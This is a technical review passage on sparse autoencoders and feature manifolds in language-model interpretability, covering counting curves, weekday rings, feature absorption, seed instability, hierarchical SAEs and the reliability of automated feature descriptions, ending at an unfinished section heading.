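
*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

The team began with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features tracked the character count, each over a limited range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. The ten features, with two or three active at a time, reproduced this curve closely.

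Removing the curve's main dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues used a line that had reached 42 characters, with a limit of 50 and "aluminum" as the next word. They replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

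The curve also makes it simpler to explain how the model detects the end of a line. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. The dot product is then large when the number of characters remaining is within a particular range. Describing the same step with features takes many interactions between count features and width features, which the team calls a "complexity tax".

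However, the team found the curve by way of the features. Its first attempt, which used only probes and patching, made little progress because the team was probing for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. Fitting a curve also takes researchers a lot of time, and it is much harder when they don't know which variable to fit. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, though automated descriptions often missed their role in counting.

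### A ring or seven separate points?

If a concept is a curve, the points between its named values should also be meaningful. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day of the week and steered along it. The model's preferred answer moved through the days in order. Steering in a straight line from one day to another made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line between days three steps apart would pass within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from any day's usual activation. Steering along curves also worked better than steering in straight lines for months, letters and ages.

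A smooth curve through the seven points for the days of the week also crosses the gaps between them, whether or not the model ever uses those gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Later layers were least sensitive to small changes at the seven days and more sensitive between them. Earlier research suggests that natural activations lie in regions of low sensitivity, although Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why such regions form.

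They then looked for anything the gaps might represent, such as the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday. The new study found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, compared with one to two hours when steering equally far in a direction outside the ring.

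Prompts that left the day uncertain between two options did not produce activations in the gaps either. As prompts became less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

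Seven separate features could represent which weekday is present, but they would not record that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Weekdays may also be unusually discrete, since people name only seven of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's output changed smoothly when they steered between temperatures or colours. This is some evidence for continuous curves, but the weekday results show that one layer's output can change smoothly even when an earlier layer's changes in steps.

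### How an SAE divides a circle

Suppose an activation of length one can lie anywhere on a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with m evenly spaced directions, using only the nearest one at a time. If the activation is at an angle θ from that direction, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves an error of length sin θ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where θ = π/m and the squared error is sin²(π/m).

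| Directions m | Arc covered by each | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.017 | 0.006 |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the error to roughly a quarter by dividing the same circle into narrower arcs, but the SAE finds no new concept. An analyst who reads the features one by one could mistake the circle for 24 concepts.

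If two features can be active at once, four directions (right, left, up and down) are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The point (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 units right plus 0.8 units up. These strengths add up to 1.4, while a single feature pointing directly at the activation would need a strength of only 1. An L1 penalty increases with total strength, so extra directions can reduce it even when four already reconstruct everything. With m evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbours needs a total strength of 1/cos(π/m), which falls from 1.41 with four directions to 1.04 with twelve and 1.01 with twenty-four.

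The SAE does not learn one feature for the whole circle because of the shape of the region where a ReLU feature is active. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that this region lies on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary crosses a circle, it cuts off an arc. The region where several features are all active is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region that contains the whole circle also contains everything inside it, so no group of features that must all be active can pick out the ring while excluding other activations in the middle. This argument applies to ReLU SAEs but not necessarily to TopK SAEs, where features compete to be active and their regions need not be convex.

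Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the SAEs spread each curved concept over many partly redundant features. The neatest representation would use a small, fixed group of features, about as many as the concept has dimensions. Because the SAEs spread concepts more widely, adding features well beyond that number kept improving the reconstructions. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

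The team suggests that this explains several known weaknesses of SAEs. Strengthening one feature may push an activation off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. Different training runs may also divide the same curve differently, producing different dictionaries. Curved concepts probably don't fully explain the differences between runs, since Delisle and Tan traced much of the difference in GPT-2 to a single dominant direction.

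### When curved concepts use up a dictionary

If dividing a common curve ever more finely keeps reducing the loss, a larger SAE might do that instead of learning rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how to divide N features among the concepts in the data so as to minimise

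total loss = Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the ith most common concept, nᵢ is the number of features allocated to it, and L(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on that concept. Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature represents only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

A concept with a single direction needs only one feature, so if all concepts were like this, the SAE would learn the N most common ones. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that common concepts get features first. For curved concepts, the researchers assume that pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) and L(n) to n^−β. A larger α makes rare concepts rarer, and a smaller β means that extra features on the same concept keep reducing L(n) for longer.

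The number of concepts found grows in proportion to N if β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is less than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was curved and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

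A circle is unlikely to cause this. In the example above, the error falls roughly as 1/m², so β is 2, and α would have to exceed 2 to cause harm. Surfaces with more dimensions are more of a concern, because halving the spacing between directions takes many more features. When the team trained SAEs on artificial hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times as large would lower the loss on the concept by 13 percent. Over a practical range of sizes, this would look much like the irreducible error that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4's SAEs.

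But when the activations varied in length as well as direction, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension, which for a circle would mean the four directions above. This is likely because a feature with a fixed threshold covers different arcs at different lengths. If a feature is active when its dot product exceeds 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on each side of its direction on a circle of radius 1, 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and nothing on a circle of radius 0.5. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in radius, so they look more like cones. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that curved concepts do not cause harmful scaling.

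Their checks on real SAEs were inconclusive. Log-log plots of how often features fire against their rank had slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The researchers took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values imply a negative α, and the harmful condition could not hold over the range they measured. SAE features may also fire at different frequencies from the underlying concepts. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gave an α between 0.07 and 0.34.

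They also looked for features with almost parallel directions, which would be expected if many features covered one small surface. Some dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead, so the features were not dividing up a surface. But evenly spaced directions on a circle become this similar only when there are at least 26 of them, and surfaces with more dimensions can hold far more features at the same spacing. The check therefore does not rule out coarser divisions.

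### Methods that combine features and shapes

Grouping an SAE's features after training can recover a curve. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction, but features that cover distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which scores each pair of features after allowing for how often each is active. The score is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A score of either sign can show that two features belong to the same curve.

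In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these scores separated the three concepts, while the similarity between feature directions did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The team regards the method as a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups. Dooms and Gauderis have proposed bilinear autoencoders to find manifolds directly.

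Other methods map the relations between features. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train an SAE together with a graph that links narrow features to broader "parents". A feature can have no parents, one or several. The method accepts a set of parents only if they are usually active when the child is, together they resemble the child's contribution, and the child still improves the reconstruction once they are included. The graph then guides further training, and the cycle repeats until the SAE and the graph are stable. Shen and colleagues report that the method recovered every parent set in an artificial test and that its features worked better for interventions than ordinary SAE features. Such a graph suits hierarchies better than rings like the days of the week, because Monday and Tuesday are neighbours but neither is a broader concept that includes the other.

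*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called ball mapper to draw topological maps of a dictionary's features. Ball mapper covers the feature vectors with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. In a map of Gemma 2 2B's features, one node between the food and animal regions contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

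The maps keep neighbouring features together, while ordinary two-dimensional plots can separate them. However, Yan and colleagues select features by their automated descriptions, so a wrong description can put a feature on the wrong map. The maps also show how the dictionary's features relate to one another, and these relations can differ from the shape of the activations.

### What would settle the matter

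SAEs and topological summaries answer different questions about the same activations.

| Question | SAE | Topological summary, such as a barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Which concept is present? | Suggests one, once someone has described the active features | Does not identify concepts |
| Where is it in activation space? | Gives directions and strengths | Discards position and direction |
| Can a researcher intervene? | Yes, by changing a feature, though this may move the activation off a curve | Not directly, but it can help select examples for a steering vector |
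| What is the overall structure? | Only if someone groups the features afterwards | Counts pieces, loops and voids, and gives their scales |

The answer may differ between concepts. A curve describes a concept better than a single direction if natural activations fill the space between the concept's named values and if moving through that space in an early layer has intermediate effects. Weekdays appear to fail both tests. A persistent homology barcode could help with the first test. On a ring of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of about 0.87 if the points form seven tight clusters, but near zero if they fill the ring evenly. Counting loops would not distinguish the two cases, since both have one.

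Temperature and colour would make better test cases because they vary continuously. Researchers could fit a curve to some temperatures and use it to predict how the model responds when they move an early activation to temperatures left out of the fit. They could make the same predictions with a group of SAE features that has the same number of adjustable values. If the curve predicts the responses better, it is the better unit of analysis for that concept. If the features do equally well, the curve mainly describes how they are ordered.

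## Is there one correct set of features?

If a language model has units of its own and SAEs find them, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it includes everything the model represents) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers have tested whether SAEs find such a set by changing the dictionary's size, random starting point or training data while keeping the language model fixed.

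### Larger dictionaries split features

The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco feature. It becomes two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million-feature dictionary, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this in their one-layer model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into features for its letters, its digits and encoded ordinary text.

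Feature splitting would be compatible with one correct set of features if the narrow features were the true units and the small dictionary lacked room for them. Splitting should then stop once the dictionary is large enough. But if a concept lies along a curve, an SAE can keep dividing it indefinitely.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not come from splitting. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the two larger dictionaries, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary were related to them.

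Some feature splits do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". An analyst can easily find both and combine them.

### When a specific feature silences a general one

Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a related failure they named feature absorption. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and looked for SAE features that tracked a word's first letter. One feature appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). But it did not activate on the word "short", even though the model could spell it.

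A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the general feature was on other words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing this feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Removing only the part of the feature orthogonal to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

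The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let the perpendicular unit vectors s and w be the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". The activation for "short" is s + w. If an SAE has one feature for each direction, both must activate at strength 1, so the L1 norm of the code is 2. If the "short" feature instead points along s + w, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty. The encoder can keep the general feature off for "short" by taking the dot product of the activation with s − w, which is 1 for other words that begin with S and 0 for "short".

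Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them all. The researchers then made a specific feature, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only with a general one, present in 25 percent. The SAE merged the two directions into one feature, and its general feature did not activate when the specific one was present, which was a fifth of the times it should have been active.

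They found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it omits cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature is weakened but still active. It also covers only spelling and the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

A feature that fires on words starting with S, except for "short", is unlikely to be one of the model's own units. Linear probes classified first letters better than any SAE's features did, so the activations contained a direction for this information that the SAEs had failed to isolate. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent.

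### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size more systematically with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They kept the training text and sparsity penalty the same and varied the number of features from 768 to 98,304. They also compared two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of its features' contributions, so researchers can add a feature from a large SAE to a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature mostly repeats what the small SAE already represents, and researchers can swap it with its counterparts in that SAE. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classified a feature as novel if its cosine similarity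 with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 SAE was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest features in the smallest dictionary was about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Some of the smaller SAE's error therefore came from missing concepts, not only from representing concepts too coarsely.

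Even if a small dictionary lacks some concepts, a larger one could contain them all. The first doubling in dictionary size cut the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22. The last doubling still reduced it, but only from 1.21 to 1.14.

### Training an SAE on another SAE's directions

Stitching also revealed that some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could learn one feature for each of the nine combinations, and a blue square would activate only one. The larger SAE's code is sparser, but each of its features combines a colour with a shape.

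Leask and colleagues looked for composite features with a "meta-SAE", which reconstructs feature directions instead of activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries and gave it 2,304 features, with an average of four active per direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

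As a check, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a 3,072-feature SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of features in small ones.

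However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from another famous German scientist may be in the other 45 percent. A model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction is partly a sum of others. This is strong evidence that many features are not geometrically atomic, but weaker evidence about how the model uses them. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

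### Changing only the random seed

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights and has nothing to do with the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

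Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, maximising the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so shared features can differ considerably.

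Only 42 percent of the features were shared. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear descriptions, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

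Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, in line with Delisle and Tan's results for the most influential features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many more seeds to measure how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to its own was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. They found that 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose's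 42 percent isn't directly comparable, because they studied a different model with a larger dictionary and also required the encoder directions to match.

The design of the SAE made a large difference:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
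| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share at first, but in the main setup the share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

### Unstable features in a shared subspace

The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

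They also argue that unstable features reflect real structure. If several concepts lie in one plane, two SAEs could reconstruct the plane equally well using different sets of directions, so the plane would recur even though no single feature did. They tested this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

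In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. But this shared subspace had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65 percent), and any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge their explanation may not apply to every unstable feature.

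They also found a way to make dictionaries more consistent. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and consisted mostly of stable features. A dictionary can therefore be both stable and accurate, though this method requires training several SAEs first.

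### Changing the amount of training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. Each comparison kept the language model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity setting and number of training steps fixed. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

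| Design | Activations | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After 25 million activations, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did, but most BatchTopK features were still far from their final directions. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would wrongly conclude that training had nearly finished.

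These figures do not show how much of the disagreement is due to data. Comparing two SAEs trained on the full 500 million activations with different seeds would show this, and those SAEs might also share fewer than half their features. In two of the three pairs of matching features that the paper describes, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. Agreement might be even lower with different starting weights.

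Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, given four conditions. Both SAEs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same distribution, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The last condition is close to the uniqueness that defenders of canonical features need to establish, so the theorem is not evidence for it.

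### One dictionary, slightly different text

Even with a single dictionary, the features for an object can depend heavily on the words around it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) kept the language model, the SAE and the sentence frame fixed and added up to five adjectives before a noun, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If features worked like a list of properties, the second sentence should activate the same shovel features as the first, plus some for yellow.

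Across 200 such sequences, typically 20 to 60 percent of the features active on the bare noun were inactive on the same noun when it followed the adjectives. This share grew with the number of adjectives. Absorption could explain some of the loss, since a feature for yellow tools might replace one for tools. But the pattern was similar in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, so other causes are probably involved.

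This experiment is weaker evidence against canonical units than the seed studies because it does not compare dictionaries. Adding "yellow" changes the activation, so different units might be active even if the model has a fixed set. Counting features as either on or off also exaggerates small changes near the threshold. Among the lost features that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80 percent were close to the threshold at the noun, not strongly suppressed. The result is still evidence against reading a list of active features as a list of an object's properties.

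### Dictionaries with levels

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep general features intact as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the features up to a certain point in the dictionary, then a longer stretch, and finally all of them:

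loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

plus any terms for sparsity or dead features. Each x̂ uses a larger share of the dictionary than the one before. If "starts with S" is in the smallest share and "short" is not, silencing the general feature on "short" makes x̂₁ worse, because no other feature is available to supply the missing direction. In a simulation with general and specific features, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general ones and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

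The benefit carries over to real models. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had competitive reconstruction and substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, though they did not eliminate these problems.

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which specific feature belongs to which general one. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build these relationships into the network by assigning features to parents and letting a feature activate only if its parent is active. They point out that one feature can be active only when another is without being a more specific version of it. For example, a feature for political parties was active only when a feature for times of day and weekdays was, but the time feature was only weakly active on those tokens and was unrelated to politics.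 They therefore also train the parent to help reconstruct the child's concept.

In tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and found more pairs that passed both conditions. But they had many dead features, and some of the remaining pairs failed the test of shared meaning. In both designs, the researcher chooses the number and size of the levels, so a neat hierarchy in the dictionary is partly a result of the design. Researchers would need to show that the hierarchy recurs under other choices before attributing it to the language model.

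### Can several descriptions all be right?

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing activation space into categories that people can divide further. In the same way, a map of California and a street map of San Francisco can both be accurate without either being the one correct way to divide up the land.

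This is a good answer to splitting, because eleven narrow features can fit inside one broad feature. It is less convincing for absorption, because a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short" is a faulty description at every level of detail. It also doesn't explain why two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, divide the space differently. Defenders of this view need something like Gerasimov and colleagues' account to explain that, in which the subspace is real and the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. The unit of analysis would then sometimes be a group of features.

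Accepting several descriptions is a problem for enumerative safety, which depends on a complete list of features. A safety guarantee that holds for one dictionary could fail for another that divides the same activations differently. This is much less of a problem for someone who uses features only to generate hypotheses.

### What would show that a canonical set exists

Disagreement between SAEs cannot prove that no canonical set exists, because a method can fail to recover the true features even when they exist. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues with exactly four true features, the SAE merged two of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an artificial test with 128 known features, in which one method recovered all of them when it made correct assumptions about how often the features occur, but only 3.9 percent when those assumptions were wrong.

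Agreement is not enough either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so SAEs with different seeds could all make the same mistake. The 81 percent of features that are stable under an L1 penalty may partly reflect biases that all those SAEs share. A convincing demonstration would need several results together:

- SAEs with different seeds, data samples and training objectives find nearly all the same features.
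- Beyond some dictionary size, stitching in features from larger SAEs no longer reduces the error, and the existing features stop splitting.
- A meta-SAE decomposes the features no better than it decomposes comparable directions known to be indivisible.
- The same procedure recovers the true features in artificial data that contains hierarchies and shared planes.
- The agreement disappears when the language model's weights are random.

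Gerasimov and colleagues ran a version of the last check by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, so the stability they found depends on what the language model learned. This makes the stable features the best current candidates for a partial canonical set. But the team calculated stability separately for each SAE design and dictionary size. Matching the stable features across designs and sizes would show whether the same ones recur.

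## Do feature descriptions say what features respond to?

Even a feature that reappears in every training run can have a wrong description. A language model writes the description from some of the passages that activate the feature, but these don't include passages where the feature unexpectedly stays inactive.

Suppose a feature's description is "harmful requests". The feature's precision is the share of its activations that fall on harmful requests, and its sensitivity (or recall) is the share of harmful requests on which it fires. If it fires on one harmful request in ten and on nothing else, its precision is 100 percent but its sensitivity is 10 percent. A monitor using this feature would raise no false alarms but miss nine harmful requests out of ten.

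### How a description that is too broad can score well

The "don't stop" feature that Gao and colleagues cite from Bills and colleagues is an example. Measured against the description "the word stop", the feature has perfect precision but low sensitivity. Gao and colleagues evaluated the description against the feature, so in their terms the description has low precision and perfect sensitivity.

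Such a description can get a good score if the inactive passages in the test are chosen at random. In a common kind of test, a language model sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and sorts them using only the description. It accepts all 50 activating passages, since each contains "stop". If one random passage in 100 contains the word, the model makes half a mistake per test on average, for an accuracy of 99.5 percent. But if the random passages are replaced with near misses, which researchers call hard negatives, and all 50 contain "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop", the model gets every one of them wrong. Its accuracy drops to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

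### Features that miss text like their own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without descriptions, so that a poor description could not lower a feature's score. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature, but this made its passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

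The team examined 2,061 features from a million-feature Gemma Scope dictionary. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these cases. A feature that fires on 90 percent of such passages would fire on five or fewer out of ten independent passages only about once in 600 tests.

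The new passages could also have been poor imitations. To check, people compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They rated 79 percent of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, and 83 percent of passages that had activated the feature.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The trend held across seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token. Feature absorption probably contributes, since Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

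These averages cover only fairly common and simple features. The team left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51 percent of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79 percent from the million-feature ones. The new passages also stay close to the original examples, so a feature could pass this test and still fail to fire on much of what a broad description covers.

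### SAEs trained on random networks

A feature that matches its description well may still reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

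In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and in Pythia-6.9B the two curves overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that features from their one-layer model were easier to interpret than features from a copy with shuffled weights.

Random networks can produce readable features because text is already sparse. Each token enters the network as the same vector every time, even if that vector is random. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are its directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code with different directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "papers" in an untrained network. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence, and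 the scores dropped to near chance.

The features of trained and random models still differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

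So a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The result does not show that SAEs on trained models find only word detectors, and Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming this. Their work also shows that descriptions can miss obvious patterns. In one random model, a feature's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", as in "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something.

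### Random parts inside an SAE

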